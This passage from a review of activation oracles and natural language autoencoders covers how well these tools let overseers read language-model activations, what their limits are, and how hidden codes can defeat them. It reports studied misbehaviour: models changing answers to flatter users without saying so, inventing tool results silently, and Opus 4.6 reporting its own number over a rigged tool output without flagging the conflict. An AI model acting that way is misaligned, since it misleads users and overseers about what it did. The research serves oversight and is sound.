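All of these models had about 8 billion weights, and the trained verbalizer had trained on only one kind of data. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with activation oracles, which train on more varied tasks. The original dataset was not public, so they made a shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. The target's input was "My name is" followed by the person's name. None of the oracles had trained on the biographies or on activations from a model trained on them.

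On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would usually score 3 to 5%. The oracles therefore probably recovered some facts that were in neither the input nor their own weights, as they had with the secret words in the Taboo test.

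Still, about six out of seven answers on the open models were wrong, and it is unclear how much better an ideal reader could have done. There were too few examples of each value to train a probe, so Karvonen and colleagues point instead to the 25% that a probe reached on the earlier, related dataset. The target models' activations may also not represent the facts reliably, because the models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. On Claude, all the training mixtures did about equally well, so more varied training cannot explain the higher score there. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have stored the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle mattered.

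### A trial on safety tasks

PersonaQA and the secret-keeping tests use models that researchers altered for them. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) mostly tested the published oracle for Qwen3 32B on the unaltered model, with questions an overseer might ask. They call the result a "meaningful negative update" on whether oracles are useful in their current form, but say they may have used the oracles for the wrong things.

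Many of the answers were too vague to check. The researchers asked 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic, and another language model classified 49.4% of the answers as generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When Qwen was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about melting ice cubes, it mentioned eggs laid by hens.

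Three further tasks were meant to rule out text inversion. In one, Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without showing its working, and the oracle had to predict the answer before Qwen gave it. The oracle kept producing numbers such as 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369, and even for 1 + 1. On the harder problems, Qwen may not have computed the right answer at that point either. The researchers also note that the right number might have been high on the oracle's list of possible answers, but they did not test this rigorously.

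The researchers also tested whether the oracle could detect flattery. They found about 200 moral dilemmas where Qwen reliably changed its verdict if the user hinted at a preference, without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They gave the oracle Qwen's activations from its whole reply to ten prompts with a hint and ten without. The oracle distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60. With ten cases in each group, the standard error for random guessing is about 0.13, so 0.60 could easily be luck. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training examples. The probe may also have relied on which answer Qwen chose, since Qwen always chose A without the hint and B with it.

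The third task held the text fixed while the target model's situation changed. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems. In one problem of each pair, the user gave all the necessary information, such as a pool's length and width, and in the other some was missing. The researchers picked 54 short phrases from Qwen's reasoning on the complete problems, like "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle received activations for these words only and had to say whether Qwen lacked information.

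| Problem | Phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete problem | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly named what was missing. The difference between 59% and 78% therefore seems to come from the wording. However, Qwen may not represent the gap while processing such a neutral phrase, in which case even a perfect reader would fail. A probe trained on the same 54 phrases could help settle this.

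### Why a model changes its mind

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, with a word like "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen's work on arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle activations for a few tokens around each moment and asked what Qwen was uncertain about or considering. About 10% of the answers were specific and correct. After they removed cases where a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, roughly 100 of these answers were left, about 5% of the total.

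These might be cases where the oracle read Qwen's reasons. To check, the researchers edited earlier reasoning to give Qwen a different reason to reconsider, but kept the words at the turn the same. In one case, Qwen had originally confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit", but the words "units digit" appeared just before the turn, so the oracle may have guessed from them.

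The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases, and in all 8 it repeated a word from shortly before the tokens whose activations it received. It gave its old answer in five cases and a new but wrong one in two. Since attention carries information from earlier words forward, the correct updates could still be text inversion, meaning that the oracle recovered the input text from the activations. An overseer could have read those words directly.

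The oracle did better on other tasks. The researchers steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected this before the change was visible in the text. A language model given the same text detected nothing unusual. When the oracle had to choose between four possible reasons for a change of mind, it answered 66% of 15 questions correctly. A language model given only the tokens at the turn answered 47% correctly, or three fewer questions. The oracle was also better than a language model at predicting the neighbouring words, the task that made up most of its training.

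The pirate result may help explain why oracles do well on altered models. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training a model on a secret could work much like steering, by adding a strong, constant signal to the activations. An oracle could detect such a signal well but still be poor at following ordinary reasoning.

### AObench

Bauer and colleagues agree that vagueness, hallucination and text inversion are real problems, but argue that some of the bad scores come from how researchers ask questions and grade answers. Oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to many yes-or-no questions. On Bauer and colleagues' own flattery test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. When they instead ranked cases by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No", the AUROC was 0.83, so the oracle had picked up a signal that was not visible in its yes-or-no answers.

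This does not fully explain the earlier 0.60, which was already an AUROC. However, an AUROC calculated from plain yes-or-no answers would have the same bias, and the two studies used different examples. The new figure is encouraging but does not show whether the signal came from Qwen's motives or from the text of its reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a collection of eleven tests for comparing oracles. It includes versions of the flattery, missing-information and arithmetic tasks, the Taboo secret words, and a test in which the oracle must predict how the target would answer if someone interrupted its reasoning. The cleanest check for text inversion uses activations for exactly the same tokens in different contexts and measures whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report that their changes to training significantly improved results on this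 test, which is the best sign so far that the failure in 53 of 54 cases is not inherent to the method.

The combined score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. A specificity score, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The oracle also hallucinated less often when it received activations for more tokens. Some of these measurements are shaky because language models graded many of the answers, and Bauer and colleagues found their grading noisy. Bauer and colleagues also report a modest gain from reading several layers at once in their longer paper, but no substantial gain in their ICML conference abstract.

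Bauer and colleagues also tried a more demanding text-only baseline. They trained a model for the same task as the oracle but gave it the text up to that point instead of the activations. This model started as a copy of the target, so it could in principle compute the same activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and do not regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains or help to audit an altered model, but they would be no better for monitoring than a trained model that reads the transcript.

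### Behaviour that nobody implanted

A much larger comparison with text-only reading came in August 2026, in *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. They had an AI agent search real user conversations for surprising behaviour and find its causes by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed that a function called with 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

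The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the transcript whether such an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions on either target model. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

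The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled Opus about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually referred to both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never to a causal link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder described the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think this is why tools that find implanted secrets can fail on natural behaviour. A secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong there. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, and the auditor needs to find out how the model used it. Their test is limited to causes that someone can demonstrate by editing a prompt. Overseers would most want a verbalizer where no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being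 tested affected a model's answer.

They also tested whether a model has special access to its own workings by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's behaviour as well as the other model did itself. By contrast, in earlier work by Li, Guo and colleagues, a trained Qwen model predicted itself much better than a Llama model could.

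### Controls for a convincing test

Together, these studies suggest four controls for anyone who wants to show that a verbalizer reads activations:

| Control | What the researchers do | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No activation | Ask the verbalizer the same question without any activations | Whether it can answer from its own weights |
| Text only | Give a comparable model the transcript instead | Whether the text was enough |
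| Swapped activations | Keep the words and the question, but take the activations from another model or context | Whether the answer changes with the target |
| Facts the reader lacks | Teach the target something the verbalizer has never seen | Whether the verbalizer can report what it could not have supplied |

One way to test whether an oracle reads activations is to remove them and see whether its answers get worse. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models know about but lie about because of censorship. Its answers were as good or better without activations. The oracle was a modified copy of Qwen, so it already knew the facts, and its training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control as a standard check. But the oracle was never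 trained to answer without activations, so a bad answer without them does not prove that it was reading them when it answered well.

The result of a text-only comparison depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age, an author's native language or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. Evidently its activations held information about the authors that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model would not have needed the activations.

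Giving different target models the same text tests whether the same verbalizer reads their activations. If it were only reconstructing the text or relying on its own knowledge, its answers would not depend on the target. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using copies of one base model, each trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts were identical for every copy and contained none of these words. The verbalizer named the right word at 12 to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most.

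False positives matter as much as correct answers. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that most secret words rarely appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret word, but "book" appeared in 40% of them. Without the swap, the high score for "book" would have looked like a success.

A test with facts that the verbalizer lacks needs many possible answers, so that lucky guesses are rare, and names that don't hint at the answers. It also needs separate evidence, such as a successful probe, that the target's activations contain the facts. Otherwise, a score of zero could mean either that the verbalizer failed to read the facts or that they weren't there. Instead of inventing facts, Li and colleagues suggest using models whose training data end at different dates, or collecting questions that the target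 and the verbalizer answer differently when they read the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it has probably read some information from them.

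## Natural language autoencoders: explanations trained without labels

The readers described so far mostly learned from answers somebody supplied, such as "deceptive", a description of a neuron or the contents of a system prompt. For much of what a model computes, nobody knows the right answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained a verbalizer without such answers. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then restores it. Here the compressed form is ordinary text, so the researchers call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder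 (NLA).

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and published it in March 2026 as Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the two methods differ in how training begins. Chalnev first trained the verbalizer on questions like those in LatentQA and on predicting nearby tokens, while Anthropic first trained its verbalizer on descriptions written by another model. Anthropic also applied the method to much larger models and used it to audit them.

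### From activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA begin as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt containing an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token. The researchers scale the activation $h$ and insert it in place of the placeholder's usual input vector. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of a few short paragraphs.

The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, takes its own activation at the last token, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The result is the rebuilt activation $\hat h$. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two vectors:

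$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

The average is over activations from a large body of text and the explanations the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, can't report anything the target stores in an activation's length. An NLA also covers only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network for most of the Claude models.

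An NLA receives no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage over activation oracles, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question. If an NLA's explanation describes the user as a doctor, nothing in the NLA's prompt suggested the idea.

### Fraction of variance explained

The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

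$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns the average gives 0. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, an NLA produces these reconstructions:

| Source text | Activation $h$ | Reconstruction $\hat h$ | Squared error |
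| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| War report | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Tax form | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Football match | (0, −1) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 |

For the recipe, the error is $(1 - 0.8)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.4$. The four errors average 0.3. The average activation is (0, 0), and each activation is a distance of 1 from it, so always returning the average would give an error of 1. The FVE is therefore $1 - 0.3/1 = 0.7$.

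### A start on summaries, then two kinds of update

When both models started as plain copies of the target, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

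The summaries are a kind of label, but Claude wrote them from the text, so nobody had to know what the activation contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases.

In the main stage, the two models train together without summaries. Each step works like this:

1. The researchers collect a batch of activations from the target.
2. The verbalizer writes explanations for each activation.
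3. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into a vector.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error. This is ordinary regression, since the right answer is the original activation.
5. The verbalizer's weights change to make explanations with a small error more probable.

The last step needs reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for what it produces. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the words it happens to choose, so there is no correct text for it to imitate. Its reward is the negative error:

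$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

For the open models, the method compares several explanations of the same activation and favours the better ones. In the example, the recipe's explanation scored −0.4. Another explanation of the same activation that led to the reconstruction (1, 0) would have scored 0, and the verbalizer would have become more likely to write it. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries helps keep the English readable.

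The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this stage took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation.

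The explanations also became more informative during training. Scores for three Claude models improved on five tests with known answers, though for Opus 4.6 the share of correct classifications rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful mainly for comparing NLAs with each other.

### A good reconstruction from a false explanation

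The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Suppose the verbalizer in the example writes "cooking" for the recipe and "war" for the war report. If it instead swapped the two words everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations, the reconstructions and the FVE of 0.7 would stay the same, but both explanations would be false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let $\text{AV}$ be the verbalizer, $\text{AR}$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any consistent exchange of texts for other texts. Then

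$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}$$

where $\circ$ means that the operation on the right comes first. The exchange and its reversal cancel out, so no score based only on reconstruction can guarantee that a person will read the explanations correctly. The proof leaves open whether good reconstruction and true explanations tend to go together in practice.

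Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They first trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on normal summaries and another on statements that Claude had been told to make related to the text but false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in a text about a Latin American textile workshop came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After this first stage, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.61 and the other had 0.33. By the end of training, they had reached 0.70 and 0.68. Yet Claude judged only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims plausible given the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

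One reason may be that the reconstruction depends on only a small part of the explanation. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which deleting the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affected it. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

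Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 steps. They also had Claude work a love of Carthage into the wording of its summaries, which was harder to separate from the rest. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. So training may remove an irrelevant bias from Claude's summaries, but a false statement can survive if it helps identify the activation.

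### A private code between the two models

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a code that people can't read. In some of Anthropic's early runs without the supervised start, the explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes by editing finished explanations and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. The reconstructor was therefore not relying much on exact wording or order. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but those edits also remove information, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

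However, the harmless edits don't change what an explanation claims. If the verbalizer always named the wrong king to indicate a certain dynasty, the name would remain after paraphrasing and translation. Zhang and Turner suggest that the NLA trained on false statements may work partly this way, with the reconstructor learning which falsehoods go with which texts.

Denamganaï looked for private conventions by swapping the reconstructors of two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma 3 12B. Each reconstructor had to compare an explanation with nine accounts of a conversation and pick the true one. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it used Qwen's explanations at least as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in some tests, so these explanations seem to contain some conventions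 that an outside reconstructor misses.

### Copying the input

A verbalizer could also get a high reward by quoting the target's input, since the reconstructor is a modified copy of the target and would compute something similar from the same words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sentences copied from the input. Many inputs were too long to copy in full, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens.

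A short quotation may be enough for a good score, though. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations from a standard NLA for Qwen3-8B shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text. When they let the verbalizer read activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, this rose to 11.2. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of explanations, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA that read 12 activations. A short piece of the input was therefore enough to get most of that NLA's score, although they did not find that the extra copying made its explanations less useful in their tests.

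Zhao and colleagues explicitly reconstruct the text as a first step. They report that even a small Qwen3-4B model trained for this outperformed verbalizers made from the larger target models.

### Claims that go beyond the activation

Like an activation oracle, an NLA's verbalizer can report things that the target never inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't trace a statement in an explanation to a particular part of the activation. As a partial check, they compared explanations with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations, and generally saw strong agreement. But the features represent broad concepts and the explanations are often more specific, so a feature for Korean history can support the claim that a text is about Korean history but not that it mentions a certain king.

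They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret this result differently. If the reconstructor were responding to truth, they argue, false claims related to the text should count as little as unrelated ones. The observed order suggests that it responds to how close a claim comes to the right region of activation space, and true claims are the closest on average. They give the example of an explanation that says "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news".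 The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second half with a false account of the model's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

Their argument about the order is not conclusive, since a related falsehood usually contains some truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 1,517 claims made by the released Qwen NLA. Dingeto altered claims instead of deleting them, and found that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

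### Which claims are more reliable

An explanation often identifies the subject correctly but gets the details wrong. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a text states that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the sentence as revealing somebody's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about ordinary texts. According to rates that Zhang and Turner quote, 64% of claims about themes passed this check, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente's team also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. The team therefore recommends reading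 explanations for themes and repeated points.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. The researchers had expected it to fall, since true claims contribute more to reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which announced a public demonstration of two of Anthropic's NLAs, Lin and Chanin (2026) warned users about confabulation and asked for evaluations that can't easily be gamed.

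Later studies on smaller models found that training makes the problem worse. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the supervised start to 7.6% at the end. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. They also checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

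| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun | Their modified method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The studies used different target models and different judges, which may explain why they found different trends. None found that training reduced confabulation. A higher FVE doesn't indicate greater reliability across models either, since Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61 but made far more plausible claims than Zhang and Turner's.

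Explanations full of false claims can still be informative. Given only an explanation from one of the released NLAs, a language model picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Denamganaï tested the limits of this by having a monitor (a language model or a reconstructor) try to rank one true account of a conversation above eight others. On a scale where 0% is the result with an unrelated explanation and 100% is a perfect ranking, monitors for Qwen scored 58 to 74% when the other accounts came from different conversations. When the other accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92 to 100% when it read the transcript. Replacing the explanation with an activation oracle's answer gave only 19%.

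### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward for the last 50 steps of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared explanations with the text and with likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added by steering.

Using this kind of supervision throughout training made the explanations vague. For example, one text described a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA's explanation placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised NLA's gave a "likely university setting". The supervised NLA's explanation contains fewer errors partly because it is less specific.

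Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that an explanation can contain useful information without increasing the usual reward. In the worked example, suppose an explanation establishes only that the activation is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). A reconstructor that has to return a vector of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2 whatever it guesses, the same as without the explanation.

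Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the explanation now helps by ruling out (0, 1). In the table above, Flow-NLA lowers the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with the reruns, while the explanations remain about as useful. Most claims are still unsupported, because the new reward doesn't check them against the text either.

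### Reusing a trained NLA

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so it helps if the NLA still works on later versions of its target. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs can read lightly retrained versions without further training, and that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. In what they describe as a very unscientific trial, Lin and Chanin also gave verbalizers the feature directions of sparse autoencoders, and sometimes got reasonable labels for them.

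A trained verbalizer can also become an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and taught each version to answer Pan and colleagues' questions. All four beat an oracle trained on the questions alone. But more NLA training did not steadily improve the oracle, and the version taken right after the initial supervised training sometimes did best. These results from Anthropic only partly support Bauer and colleagues' expectation that NLAs would be a better starting point than predicting nearby text.

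Oracles that had first learned to reproduce the preceding tokens were often about as good and took less compute to train. On one test, though, the ones trained most on this task tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. All the oracles were sensitive to wording, and their scores shifted by up to 10% when the researchers rephrased a question. They also made up answers and stated them confidently, and the researchers found these errors harder to assess than an NLA's.

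Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, adapted the method to describe what a model does to an activation. The verbalizer receives the difference between the vector that enters the first layer and the one that leaves the last. On a very small Qwen model, the FVE rose from 0.12 after the supervised start to 0.50. Hao then checked whether each of 100 explanations made a plausible prediction about the next token, and whether it correctly named the tokens that the model had made more or less likely. 48 explanations were right on each check, but only 20 were right on both, slightly fewer than the 23 expected if the two were unrelated.

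### Claims about the model's thinking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation only for claims about the input text, so the rates above don't apply to claims about the target's plans, suspicions or reasons, which are the ones that interest overseers. In its announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that such claims could be wrong in the same way and are harder to check, and advises confirming them by independent methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is hardest to follow in the most important cases. Researchers can check an explanation of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or inspecting its training data, but they have no independent record of a hidden goal that nobody planted.

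Denamganaï tested whether a hint caused Qwen's and Gemma's answers to multiple-choice questions by running the questions with the hint and then without it. A linear probe could detect from either model's activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but monitors reading the NLA explanations recovered little of this information. The explanations never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, with misleading marks next to wrong answers. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe makes this explanation less likely to hold in general, though the models and hints were different.

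Another possibility is that the information is present but contributes too little to reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this on maths problems that Qwen had to answer without showing its working. Early in training, the explanations named a plausible solution method increasingly often. Later they did so less often, even though reconstruction kept improving.

Their test of invented answers was more encouraging. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where Qwen made up a result without saying so. Some explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the result as fake. A judge saw such signs only about 1% of the time in transcripts without an invented result. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and someone reading the transcript could probably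 also have noticed that the tool had failed.

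## What natural language autoencoders found in audits of Claude

Before Anthropic releases a model, researchers audit it for unwanted behaviour and try to find the causes. They used an NLA in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what it contributed. Nobody knows the right answers in advance in such an audit, so the researchers looked for recurring themes in the NLA's explanations and tried to confirm them with other checks, which varied a lot in strength.

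### Replies in Russian to an English prompt

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's explanations already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka". A language model's activations can't depend on words that come later, so something else must have prompted those references. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

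Researchers searched the NLA explanations for names of languages in five transcripts where the model switched to a different language each time. The explanations named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it. They rarely named other foreign languages, so the mentions were not random. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of the other language.

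From this, the researchers knew what to look for. A model could learn to guess a user's native language if someone had translated the prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers later found such training examples. This is a good check on the explanations, because the faulty data exist whether or not the explanations are true. A stricter check would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether it stops switching languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that an activation oracle would have led them to the examples, since nobody would have thought to ask it the right question.

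In another case, the researchers used the NLA to follow up a suspicion they already had. Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as its answer to a maths problem although its own working kept giving 24, and they suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes disregarded surprising results from its software tools. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its system prompt said that users could not see the tool's output, but also told it to report results accurately.

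According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that number in its reply. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph of sparse autoencoder features. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

The graph supports this account of where 491 came from, but it does not show whether the model meant to mislead the user. The explanations referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to hide it. This conclusion relies on the lack of such references at earlier tokens, which is weak evidence because an NLA can omit things the model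 represents.

### Changing a rhyme by editing an explanation

Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. The researchers repeated this study on Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model finished it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the autoencoder's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt, including one about a white jacket.

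To test whether the model was using such a plan, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor, $\text{AR}$, turned both versions of the text into activations, and the difference between them gave a steering vector:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

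Here $h$ is the model's real activation at the line break, and $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of $h$. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error they share.

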